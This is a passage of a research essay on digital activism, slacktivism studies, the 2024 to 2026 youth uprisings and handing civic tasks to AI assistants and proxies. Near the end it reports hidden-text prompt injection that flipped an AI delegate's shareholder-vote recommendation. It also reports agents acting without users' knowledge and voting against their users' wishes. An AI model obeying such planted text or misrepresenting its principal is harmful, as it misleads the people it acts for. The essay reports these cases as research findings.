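Chenoweth attributes the fall mainly to four changes in the movements themselves. They have become smaller, and more of them have tolerated violence at the fringes, which gives governments an excuse for repression. They have relied too much on marches and too little on general strikes and other kinds of noncooperation, which do more economic damage. They have also come to depend on digital organizing, which gathers crowds quickly but leaves movements easier to monitor and less able to plan, negotiate and keep up pressure.

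Digital organizing has the least evidence of the four. Chenoweth gives no figures for it and does not compare campaigns that organized online with others from the same decade. The timing fits, but Chenoweth's explanation of why digital organizing should matter relies partly on Tufekci, so the two works don't independently support the idea.

Governments may also have become harder to overthrow. Only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, less than a third of their average since 1900. The success rate for nonviolent campaigns fell to about two-thirds of its average since 1900. Armed rebels don't rely on digital organizing, so something else must have hurt them, and better-prepared governments are an obvious possible explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because violent campaigns have been succeeding less often since the 1970s, and the United States and the Soviet Union stopped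 arming rebels against each other's allies when the Cold War ended.

Chenoweth considered this explanation and gave it much less weight. Many governments, such as Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan, seemed secure until a movement toppled them, and observers decided only afterwards that they had been weak. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular government cannot fall, but it doesn't show that governments in general have stayed the same. By Chenoweth's account, they have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Governments may therefore have caused some of the changes inside movements.

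The success rate could also have fallen because starting a campaign became easier. People launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before. If online tools led some groups to attempt revolutions they would not otherwise have attempted, the success rate would fall even if the tools harmed nobody's chances. If the rate fell from a half to a third between those two decades, for example, the number of successes would still have risen slightly, from 30 to 32. The extra campaigns could also have lowered the average campaign size.

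The figures are limited in two other ways as evidence about civic delegation. Chenoweth left out thousands of campaigns with other aims, such as labour rights and corporate accountability, which have more in common with a campaign against an AI company than a revolution does. The one-year definition of success also doesn't measure whether people keep what they win. Egypt's 2011 uprising counts as a success because Mubarak fell within weeks, even though the army was back in power two years later.

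### What brings people out, and what brings them back

Social media does seem to increase protest turnout. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied a wave of protests in Russia in 2011. Cities more prone to protest might also have been quicker to join VK, the country's dominant social network, so the study looked at the home cities of students who had attended university with VK's founder. Those cities had an accidental head start because VK's first users could invite friends from home. The study also controlled for the home cities of students from several years earlier or later, to avoid simply picking out the kind of city that sends people to that university.

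More use of VK led to more protest. Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that VK did this by making coordination easier, as Olson's theory would predict, and not by spreading criticism of the government. VK increased support for the government. Cities whose users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, and the effect appeared only once use of VK passed a certain level. Both findings make sense if people need to be on the same network to find each other.

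In China, where the government tightly controls online platforms, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found that social media greatly raised the probability of protest waves in many cities at once, even though it carried very little content that explicitly helped people organize. Perhaps it was enough for people to learn that others were protesting.

These results make it harder to blame online tools for the shrinking crowds in Chenoweth's data, although a tool can increase turnout in one country while movements elsewhere shrink for other reasons. Neither study measured whether the protesters got what they wanted or built anything that lasted, though in Russia, Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

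*Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Hong Kong that tested more directly whether people keep protesting. The researchers gave randomly chosen university students an indirect incentive to attend an anti-authoritarian protest, and randomly varied how many students in the same subject and year received one. Attending one protest made students more likely to attend later ones, but only if enough of their social network had received the incentive too.

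The result supports Tufekci's view that relationships keep a movement going, though the experiment varied the number of classmates invited and did not compare online with offline recruitment. People who see a post may come alone or because six friends shared it. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that committed, long-term movements grow through social groups, and that social media might be a powerful way to keep such groups together, although the study had not tested this.

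### The youth uprisings of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, young people who organized largely online have helped bring down governments in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 were more than twice as likely to succeed when over half of their frontline participants were young than when less than a tenth were. Campaigns with mostly young frontlines also faced harsher repression. Chenoweth and Cebul think the recent movements' lack of formal leaders helped them gather quickly and made them harder to suppress, but weakened them in negotiations because nobody could make a commitment that would hold.

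The Moroccan protesters, who called themselves Gen-Z 212, had the most limited aims. They wanted better hospitals and schools and did not try to abolish the monarchy. Security forces arrested thousands of them in 2025, and many received harsh prison sentences.

In Bangladesh, the movement began among university students who opposed a quota system for government jobs. The government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, and the killings brought out more protesters. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August. By the end of 2025, according to Chenoweth and Cebul, a provisional government appeared on course to hold elections and a constitutional referendum in 2026. Hasina's removal had led to an attempt at lasting reform, whereas Egypt's activists had lost control of events within days of Mubarak's fall.

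Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025, after police arrested two city councillors who had come to request permission for a demonstration. The United Nations counted at least 22 deaths by 29 September, a figure the government disputed. An army unit decided what followed the protests. *Quand la rupture populaire devient une trajectoire de pouvoir* (2026), an opinion piece in Madagascar-Tribune, argues, much as Tufekci does, that the lack of central leaders made the movement hard to neutralize but also made it harder to form a common strategy for what would come next.

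President Andry Rajoelina left the country on a French military aircraft on 12 October, after eighteen days of protest. The army then installed Colonel Michael Randrianirina, commander of a unit called Capsat, and promised elections within two years. A year later, the activist Mihary Rakotondravelo said the protesters' basic demands "still haven't been met", according to allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026). Rakotondravelo's group has seats on the committees meant to discuss a new constitution, but the process has stalled.

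Randrianirina has announced a first vote for July 2027, probably on the constitution, and a presidential election before December (Mandimbisoa R., *Transition de la Refondation*, 2026). But no legal text binds him to the two-year limit, and in October 2026 he ruled out any "political dialogue" (Oeil d'Afrique, *Transition à Madagascar*, 2026). The protesters may struggle to put pressure on him, since about half of the citizens in one survey distrusted their movement (*Madagascar's Youth Revolt Opens Door to Reform*, 2026).

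Nepal is the most interesting case for Tufekci's theory because protesters there made a collective decision online. *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana, 2026) describes how young people marched against corruption and a ban on social media on 8 September 2025, and security forces shot 19 of them dead. The next day, crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes, and the government of K. P. Sharma Oli collapsed. The total death toll was 77. Activists then used Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players, to choose an interim government led by the former chief justice Sushila Karki. Discord gave them a way to make at least one urgent decision together, which the crowd at Gezi lacked.

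Winning an election took more than that. The protesters had created an opening that the older parties could not fill, and an existing young party, the Rastriya Swatantra Party, used it with the help of a famous new member. The party had been founded in 2022, three years before the uprising. In the election of 5 March 2026 it won almost two-thirds of the seats, according to IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026). Its candidate for prime minister, the rapper and engineer Balendra Shah, had been elected mayor of Kathmandu as an independent in 2022. Shah took no direct part in the protests but had the young protesters' trust, according to सापेक्ष's profile on the Nepali news site Onlinekhabar, *प्रधानमन्त्री बालेनको राजनीतिक उडान* (2026). He joined the party on 28 December, less than ten weeks before the vote.

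Quick protests can also affect elections. Nepal's uprising replaced the parties that had governed for decades, which Occupy never came close to doing. But the protesters did not necessarily gain control over the new government. The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics* (2026) reports that, on the first anniversary, injured protesters and the families of the dead said the government had not delivered the medical care, jobs and other support it had promised. Critics had already accused Shah's government of bypassing institutions, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Four and a half months on, Shah government faces questions over governance* (2026).

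In November 2026 the government removed the national police chief, and the authorities detained journalists. Rabi Lamichhane, the chair of Prime Minister Shah's own party, publicly questioned both decisions and suggested that the party could step in. Ram Gurung pointed out in his Kathmandu Post column *Who is the real prime minister?* (2026) that the constitution puts Shah in charge, while a party statute from June gives Lamichhane extraordinary power. Lamichhane had an organization behind him when he challenged the prime minister.

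## Does taking an easy action make people less likely to take a harder one?

Critics of online campaigning think that someone who clicks or signs will feel they have done their part, and will then skip a meeting or march they might otherwise have attended. They call this easy support "slacktivism", a blend of "slacker" and "activism". This is a different problem from the one in Gezi Park, where the crowd was keen but the movement stalled because nobody had the authority to answer the government's offer. If the critics are right, a resident who sends an AI-written objection to the data centre becomes harder to recruit into the residents' association.

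People often confuse the claim that taking an easy action makes them less likely to take a harder one with a weaker claim, that most people who support a cause online do little else for it. The weaker claim could be true simply because most of those supporters would have done nothing anyway.

### Why either effect is plausible

Psychologists have reasons to expect that a small good deed could make people either less or more likely to do a harder one. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel free to do less after doing something good. Someone who has worn a charity's badge may feel they have already shown their support and see less need to give money. Theories of commitment instead predict that someone who freely does a small favour for a cause may come to see the cause as their own and agree more readily to a bigger request. Fundraisers use this idea in the foot-in-the-door technique, which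 begins with a request that hardly anyone would refuse.

Freedman and Fraser demonstrated in 1966 that agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door technique. Later experiments found that signing an online petition made people more willing to donate, according to *Substitute or stepping stone?* (Schumann and Klein, 2015). But the effect is unreliable. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) quotes a reviewer who found the literature "filled with failures to replicate and occasional reversals". It also suggests that licensing, where people feel they have done enough, and commitment, where a first step makes them want to do more, could operate at the same time and cancel out. An experiment that finds no average effect may therefore include some people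 who became less willing to act and others who became more willing.

### A million members and $90,776

The best evidence that most online supporters do little more than join a cause comes from a Facebook page about Darfur, the region of Sudan where a conflict that many called genocide began in 2003. Members could donate through the page and invite their friends to join. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) records who joined, who had invited them and what they gave over 989 days from May 2007. By the end, the page had 1,174,612 members, who had given $90,776, an average of just under eight cents each.

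Lewis and colleagues looked separately at the members who had joined at least 300 days before the record ended, to give everyone time to act. Of these, 99.76% never donated through the page and 72.19% never recruited anyone. Without the most influential 1% of members, and everyone they brought in directly or indirectly, the page would have had 63% fewer members and raised 47% less money. The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for people who joined on their own initiative as for those invited by a friend.

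Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". They noted that 2% to 8% of people who receive a charity's letter typically donate, and that the Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in one year. Recruitment on Facebook was more successful than fundraising. More than a quarter of members brought in someone else, though an invitation took only a few clicks.

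The page was clearly a poor way to raise money, but the figures don't show whether it stopped anyone from giving. The average donation on the page was about $29. If joining had stopped 3,200 members, fewer than three in every thousand, from sending that amount by post, the campaign would have lost more than the page raised. It is equally possible that thousands of members read about Darfur on the page and then posted a cheque. Lewis and colleagues had no record of what members did elsewhere, and no similar group of people who had never joined to compare them with.

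Other evidence supports the weaker claim. *From slacktivism to activism* (Chou, Hsu and Hernon, 2020) reports that an online campaign for the charity Heifer International reached almost 6.4 million people and produced 30 donations. In the paper's online survey of 301 people, 59% said they had probably or definitely pledged support for a cause on social media in the past six months without following it up. Neither figure shows what these people would have done if they had never seen an online campaign.

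### What people do after an easy act

Researchers need to control who takes an easy action to find out whether it changes what people do next. Schumann and Klein did this with students at a Belgian university. Each student answered questions about the environment, learned that their answers matched the views of an environmental group, and read the group's website, which the researchers had invented. Half of the students wrote a comment supporting the group, believing other members would see it. All the students then rated how willing they were to represent the group at a panel discussion about a plan to build a highway through a proposed nature reserve.

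The students who had written a comment were less willing in both experiments. In the first, which had 76 participants, they averaged 4.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.78 for the others. In the second, which had 59, the averages were 3.56 and 4.28. Each gap is about half a standard deviation, and a gap that large in actual attendance would worry an organizer. But both results were barely statistically significant. Even if the true effect is this large, experiments of this size would detect it only about half the time, and small experiments that do detect an effect tend to overestimate it. Schumann and Klein measured willingness within minutes of the comment, and they did not expect the effect to last indefinitely.

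The students who had commented felt less responsible for supporting the group offline, apparently because they thought they had already helped it. They did not feel significantly better about themselves. These results suggest a more respectable motive than vanity, which critics of slacktivism often blame.

In the third experiment, all 48 students wrote a comment. The researchers told some of them that their comment had secured the group's future and put the nature reserve within reach, and told the others that it was not enough. The students who thought their comment had worked were less willing to join a demonstration, with an average score of 3.66 compared with 4.86, and were less likely to sign a paper petition on the desk in front of them. This is fairly sensible, since there is less reason to march for a reserve that seems nearly safe. But it could hurt a campaign if supporters wrongly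 believe an easy act has worked.

The vanity explanation is based more on experiments by Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014). They asked some people to wear a charity's pin where others could see it, and gave other people the same pin in an envelope. Those who had shown their support publicly went on to help less than those who had shown it privately. But Moussaoui and colleagues point out that in two of the studies, people who had supported the cause publicly did not differ significantly in how much they helped from people who had not supported it at all. So private support may have encouraged people to help, rather than public support discouraging them. Moussaoui and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who publicly shared a video about a social cause on Facebook became more willing to volunteer than people who shared it anonymously.

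Moussaoui and colleagues suspected that the effect of an easy act depends on why people take it. In their first experiment, 184 people on a Swiss campus read a story about someone helping an old person or someone trying to impress a job interviewer. The researchers then asked some of them to wear a badge supporting blood donation, and asked everyone to volunteer for a few hours on a campaign. Among people who had read about helping, accepting a badge roughly quadrupled the odds of volunteering, although the plausible range was wide, from 1.35 to 12.27 times. The badge made no clear difference among those who had read about the interview.

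The difference between these two results was not statistically significant, so the first experiment can't establish that motives matter. The evidence is a little better when Moussaoui and colleagues combine their three experiments. An easy act generally increased later support when people had been thinking about helping, and reduced it or had no effect when they had been thinking about making a good impression. The badge probably did little for the cause, since 68% of the people who accepted one later admitted that they had not worn it.

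Outside a laboratory, people choose whether to click. *All click, no action?* gave 143 people at a university the chance to share, on their own social media page, an article from a fictional campaign against domestic violence towards migrant women. The 36 who shared it were less likely than the others to agree immediately afterwards to sign a petition, attend a demonstration or write to their MP. Their odds of agreeing to at least one of these were about 40% of those of the others. This is surprising, because one would expect the people who shared the article to be keener on the campaign. But some people dislike posting about politics where their friends can see it, and they may have preferred to sign a petition from the start.

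The researchers also told some participants that sharing had a large effect and others that it had a small one. A week later, they asked everyone what they had done for any cause during that week. Sharing was no longer associated with doing less. Among people who were already fairly active online and had been told that sharing had a large effect, those who had shared the article had taken an estimated 17% of the actions on the researchers' lists, compared with 6% for those who had not. However, "fairly active" meant about 13 minutes of online campaigning a week, and only 17 people had both shared the article and been told that sharing had a large effect.

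Good news about an easy act was therefore associated with less effort in Belgium and more effort here. Both results could be true, because people may relax about a particular goal that seems close while becoming more confident that their efforts make a difference in general. A group that wants to build that confidence without letting supporters relax could tell them that their letters helped and what remains to be done.

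The way people take an easy action may also affect how much they do afterwards. Chou and colleagues asked 93 students to support the same pledge in favour of behavioural research, then invited them to suggest ways of recruiting study participants. Students who signed their names with the cursor offered 1.82 suggestions on average, compared with 0.96 for those who typed their initials and 0.77 for those who clicked a "Like" button. The study had no group without a pledge, so signing may have motivated students, or clicking may have demotivated them.

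In a survey by Chou and colleagues, people blamed weak follow-through on a lack of accountability more than on anything else. The researchers then tried to make online pledges more binding by having people pledge in their own name and that of someone important to them. In a field experiment, this improved follow-through over three months. A residents' association that meets every month creates accountability without such a technique, because members notice who stays away.

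None of these experiments tests the simplest kind of substitution. A resident considering going to Tuesday's hearing on the data centre may realize that an assistant can send an objection in two minutes and do that instead, even if they feel as committed as before. Schumann and Klein's experiments could not detect this because the students had no plans to attend a panel discussion until the researchers mentioned one.

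### Active people do both

Survey evidence on online activism is more encouraging. Boulianne and Theocharis (2020), in *Young People, Digital Media, and Engagement*, combined 106 survey studies containing 965 estimates of how young people's use of digital media relates to their civic and political activity. Online political activities, such as joining political groups and signing petitions, were very strongly associated with offline ones. Boulianne and Theocharis thought this undermined claims of slacktivism among the young.

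It undermines the idea that the people who click and the people who march are mostly different people. But easy actions could still be replacing harder ones. Suppose keen residents all use AI assistants and go to eight meetings a year, but would go to ten without the assistants. Indifferent residents go to none and never use an assistant for politics. A survey would find that people who use assistants attend eight meetings and people who don't attend none, even though the assistants cut their users' attendance by a fifth.

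Surveys that question the same people more than once can show which activity came first. In *Using digital media reinforces inequalities in political participation*, Oser and Boulianne review all 38 such studies available between 1982 and 2017, half of them American. They found stronger evidence that political participation leads to later use of digital media than the reverse, and the relationship was stronger when the surveys were more than six months apart. Digital media therefore seemed mainly to give active people another outlet, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

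This counts against the hope that easier participation will by itself bring in people who were never organized. It also doesn't support the slacktivism theory, which predicts that people who do more online will later do less offline. But even repeated surveys can mislead, since an election may increase both online and offline activity. Many of these studies also counted reading political information online, which is quite different from signing a petition or sending an objection.

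The mix of people using an easy tool also affects whether an organization gains or loses. Suppose that a thousand residents send AI-written objections, and that 50 of them would otherwise have come to a meeting. If sending an objection makes a fifth of those 50 stay at home, the meeting loses ten people. It gains more than it loses if

950 × g > 50 × 0.2,

where g is the share of the other 950 who become interested enough to attend. They need to turn out at a rate of just over 1%. So easy action could discourage the people most likely to attend and still enlarge the meeting. On the Darfur page, 0.24% of members donated but more than a quarter recruited someone, so the chance of reaching 1% may depend heavily on what the organizers ask for. It should also depend on whether anyone follows up with the newcomers, as Han's stronger chapters did with their pools of prospects.

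### When the assistant takes the easy action

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. Participants wrote the comment, accepted the badge or clicked the button themselves, whereas delegating civic action to an assistant can require much less. A resident could approve an assistant's objection without reading it closely, or could tell the assistant once to oppose anything that would make their street noisier and hear months later that it had objected to a data centre.

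This kind of delegation might remove the useful effect of an easy act and leave the harmful one. According to commitment theory, people become attached to a cause partly because they freely chose to act for it, and an old instruction to an assistant may not feel like a choice to support this campaign. Chou and colleagues' finding that clicking led to less help than signing is weak evidence for this idea. But people can still feel that the cause has received enough help when they have done nothing themselves, and a message from the assistant saying that the council has received a strong objection on their behalf may be enough to make them feel that way.

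On the other hand, people whose assistant objects for them may not feel that they have earned a rest, since they did nothing themselves. They may pay as little attention to its objections as they do to its spam filtering, in which case delegation would have little effect on their other activity. The assistant could also tell them that a single objection rarely stops a development, and that the residents' association meets on Thursday. Judging by the third Belgian experiment, the wording of such messages could affect what people do next.

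Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning residents who face a real planning decision to one of four groups. The first would receive only information about the plan, the second would write their own objections, the third would approve objections drafted by an AI assistant, and the fourth would leave everything to the assistant. Researchers would then count how many people in each group came to the next public meeting, and how many belonged to a local association a year later. The test would have to be much larger than Schumann and Klein's three experiments, which had 183 participants in total. If 5% of residents normally attend, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%, and about 6,700 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 4%.

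## What civic work can people hand to AI assistants now?

AI assistants can already explain a planning application, write an objection to it and watch the council's agenda. In trials, they have also argued, bargained and voted on people's behalf. All these uses make more kinds of civic action easy (premise 3), but they differ in how much of the decision the person gives up. Someone who asks for an explanation still has to decide what they think and whether to act, while someone with an AI proxy may not know there was a decision to make.

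| Level | What the assistant does about the data centre | What the resident still does |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Summarizes the planning application | Forms a view and decides whether to act |
| Drafting | Writes an objection | Checks it and sends it |
| Watching | Reports that the council has scheduled a vote | Decides whether to respond |
| Standing instructions | Objects to any plan that conflicts with the resident's stated wishes | States the wishes and can correct mistakes later |
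| Negotiating | Offers to drop the objection in return for a limit on noise | Sets goals and limits |
| Voting | Casts the resident's vote in a local referendum | Chooses the proxy and can dismiss it |

*Levels of civic delegation, from least to most given up.*

### Explaining, drafting and watching

Many people already use AI for explanations. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Stanford political scientist Andy Hall mentions that he and two colleagues estimated that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters asked chatbots to research their ballots and help them choose candidates before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A voter who simply copies the chatbot's choices onto the ballot has delegated most of the decision.

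The explanations can be useful. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people investigated political questions. Those who used AI models became more accurate and better at telling true claims from false ones. People who used ordinary web searches improved about as much, so the main advantage of an assistant may be convenience.

Some services combine explaining with drafting. Massachusetts legislators file more than 6,000 bills a year, and a non-profit platform called MAPLE uses AI to summarize them and sort them by topic. It is also testing a feature that helps residents write testimony, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). Objector offers similar help with planning objections in Britain. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, also describes AI tools that help officials filter out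 machine-written comments meant to skew a consultation.

Three Greek municipalities, Argos, Xylokastro and Chania, use a non-profit's tool called OpenCouncil to record, transcribe and report on council meetings. In Bogotá, the city's chatbot Chatico sends residents updates through WhatsApp and takes reports of corruption. Brazilian activists had automated some of this work by 2016 with Rosie, software that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds, as Page recounts. Tools like these could spare a residents' association volunteer from reading council agendas. They could also tell residents who belong to no association about the data centre before the council votes.

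### Acting on standing instructions

With standing instructions, a person states their views once and the assistant chooses when to act on them. Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate questions for their users, works this way. When Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) described the site in *HABERMOLT*, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

Each agent first interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file. The user sets a "heartbeat", which is how often the agent looks for new debates. At each heartbeat, the agent joins the debates on which it seems to know enough about the user's views, and writes an opinion. It may also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and it ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method then compares the statements in pairs, and if one beats every other, it wins. Debates have no fixed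 end, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something.

Users can rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but many may never have looked, since agents can act without their users' knowledge. A correction affects only what the agent does next, so users have to find and fix each earlier mistake separately, which takes more work when the agent has been more active.

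The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each debate were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents were no more distinctive when they had more information about their users or when users ran them on their own systems.

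Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the language models' own tendencies. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people can genuinely agree. But if a thousand residents' agents objected to the data centre in similar terms, the council would struggle to tell how much of the agreement came from the residents.

The winning statements tended to be too bland to help, for example, a residents' association decide how much noise to accept. The researchers had two language models rate them on a five-point scale from pure principle to drafted policy, and the averages were 2.2 and 1.5. When a single model was told to write a specific statement from the same opinions, the averages rose to 3.9 and 2.9. That statement represented the participants less well, although the two models disagreed about how much less. The Cooperative AI Foundation's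 *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* compares Habermolt's process to a popularity contest won by statements that nobody objects to.

### Arguing on someone's behalf

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had 746 Americans each try three ways of contributing to AI policy, in random order. Each task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy.

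In the first method, direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate. On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for their own agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

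Most people therefore preferred to take part themselves. On that scale, having an agent closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, it closed 68% of the gap. Participants rated the agent's debate about as fair as direct discussion. They generally thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled" and others complained of having no control.

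The 7.6 rates a discussion in which the participant was the only human, so it doesn't measure how people would rate a public meeting. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the bots. Opinion split evenly when participants were asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but they were guessing, because none of them had tried the human discussion.

The researchers also ran 5,947 simulated debates, with AI-generated characters instead of real people, to learn which instructions gave an agent more influence. They measured influence by how close the group's budget came to the one the character wanted:

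similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |bᵢ − gᵢ|,

where bᵢ is the percentage that the character wanted for priority i and gᵢ is the percentage that the group gave it. If a character wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group split it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when their characters told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Asking for specific percentages, especially without exaggerating them, and speaking later also helped. Of the five models tested, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least. Asking agents to use more logic and fewer personal stories made no clear difference.

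People who learned these tricks could gain at the expense of those who didn't. If everyone used them, the advantage would mostly disappear, and the debates would become longer and less cooperative. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that people might manipulate the system.

The agents could also be too agreeable. In an earlier set of 1,000 simulated debates, the researchers asked for written policies instead of budgets, and the agents agreed at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority meant less for another.

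AI agents have also bargained over real goods. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, describes an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, in which agents for 69 employees struck 186 deals worth about $4,000, though buyers and sellers all used Claude.

### A personal political proxy

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a proxy that could do almost all of this work. It would learn a person's views from their voting history and their conversations with it. When a new question came up, it would predict their answer from their past behaviour and ask them only if it was unsure. It could also let them vote directly on the issues they cared about most.

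The person could test the proxy by having it predict their answers to real or invented questions and then correcting its mistakes. The corrections would help calibrate how often the proxy asks for input and show the person how far to trust it. Each person could choose how much risk to accept.

Schneier and Sanders think AI proxies could make it practical to hold votes with hundreds of questions, and with more options than yes or no. They think proxies could also give a more equal say to people who rarely vote, if everyone had equal access to one. Their most speculative idea is a huge legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote.

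A proxy that consults its owner more often makes fewer mistakes but saves its owner less work. Suppose a proxy faces 300 questions a year, leaves 50 to its owner and answers the other 250 alone. If it gets about 90% of those right, it makes about 25 mistakes. The owner needs to notice these mistakes to judge how often the proxy should ask, but judging by Habermolt, many people would never check.

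Schneier and Sanders warn that an AI proxy might misunderstand its owner, favour the company that built it or be hacked. They worry most that people could lose the habits democracy depends on. People form political preferences through education, discussion and debate. If proxies did the debating and only announced the result, people would miss the discussion that helps them decide what they think. Those who accepted the proxy's account of their views might also lose their own convictions. Schneier and Sanders remain hopeful about AI in politics, but for now they want it to support people's participation.

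The DeepMind study offers a little evidence on this concern. Participants moved an average of 15.4% of the budget between priorities after direct discussion, compared with 13.9% after an agent had debated for them. Direct discussion changed people's minds slightly more, as Schneier and Sanders would expect, but a single session can't show whether people lose a habit over several years.

### How faithfully do agents vote?

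Hall tested how well an AI agent could predict the votes of a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates. The students first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that Hall would compare their votes with an AI's. Each student then discussed their principles with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system saved what the students said for the agent to read before it voted.

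The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average. Random guessing would match 50%, and always guessing the more popular answer might do better. But two agents matched all ten votes. If all thirty agents had guessed at random, the chance of two or more perfect scores would have been less than one in a thousand.

Both successful students had made the interview harder. One noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, and told it to ask about controversial ones where it would struggle to predict her views. The other told his agent to challenge his answers. Two students are too few to show that these methods generally work, and Hall, Fleming and Mayhew call for repeated tests. The researchers also found that students often did not know what they thought. Claude sometimes suggested a principle that felt right, but at other times the students seemed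 to be letting it think for them. A more capable model could predict settled views better, but would still struggle when people had not made up their minds.

Later, the class put its agents into a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens and could buy or sell votes on three divisive shareholder proposals. The students could watch but not intervene. One student was pleased when her agent sold its vote on the proposal she cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two. Another agent voted against everything its student wanted. A third switched sides, for no clear reason, on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents wasted tokens bribing others who already agreed with them.

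The agents had learned some of their students' preferences, but almost none had learned how strongly the students held them or what they would trade away. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew also point out that the tokens had no real value, so the agents had little reason to bargain well. The researchers ran the simulation once and don't know which features of its design mattered most.

Even an agent that knows its user's views can be easy to mislead. Hall built a personal delegate on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it about a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI. The delegate recommended voting against the proposal, for the same reasons Hall would have given. Hall then added text that the AI could read but people could not see, and the delegate changed its recommendation. This took about ten minutes, according to *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*.

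Hall also built an AI adviser to imitate ISS, a firm that tells big investors how to vote. With the right instructions, its recommendations matched ISS's on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to the instructions noticeably altered the result. It was harder to mislead than an AI without those instructions, but Hall still reversed one of its recommendations by adding a visible passage that claimed support from major investors. Hall expects campaigns to begin testing the wording of ballot measures on AI models. A developer that knew residents' assistants would read its data centre application could test the wording in the same way.

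AI systems are starting to influence real votes, though mainly outside public elections. The bank JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers with a system called Proxy IQ to vote on $7 trillion of clients' assets. Unlike a personal proxy, Proxy IQ follows principles that someone at the bank has to choose. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes AI delegates that cast votes in online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens. Each delegate has an openly stated bias, such as supporting only proposals that fund public goods, and members can choose among the delegates or create their own.

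### Who are these tools for?

The OECD collected 50 examples of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that helped pay for the work, breaks them down by use in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). Fifteen used AI to make sense of what citizens had said, nine were virtual assistants, and eight provided translation. The remaining eighteen covered six other uses, such as running discussions and removing abusive comments.

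Neither publication counts how many of the tools help governments listen to citizens and how many help citizens organize. None of the nine categories is for recruiting members, training leaders or planning joint action. The foundation's brief highlights one main example for each category, and public bodies ran or commissioned eight of the nine. Cambridge's council, for example, used AI to analyse residents' comments on design guidelines for the city's northern neighbourhoods, which roughly halved the time this took. A New York non-profit built the ninth, FloodGen, so that residents could see what a flood might do to their streets and campaign about it.

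The OECD looked for examples of participation in policymaking, so it could easily have missed a union that uses AI to plan a strike. It also warns that its findings may not apply to other uses of AI in participation. A short separate passage on civil society groups describes how Silent Cry, a Michigan organization that supports prisoners' mental health, used an AI tool to analyse video interviews with former prisoners about the problems they faced after release. The OECD judged that the use of AI agents in participation was still very limited.

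The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents living under authoritarian governments, set up an "Agent Camp" to teach them to use personal AI agents. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that became popular in January 2026 and lets people choose which AI model to use. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), Alex Gladstein writes that work that once cost activists $10,000 or more can now cost between $10 and $100. He is describing his employer's programme. Cheaper work also does not necessarily win more concessions from a government.

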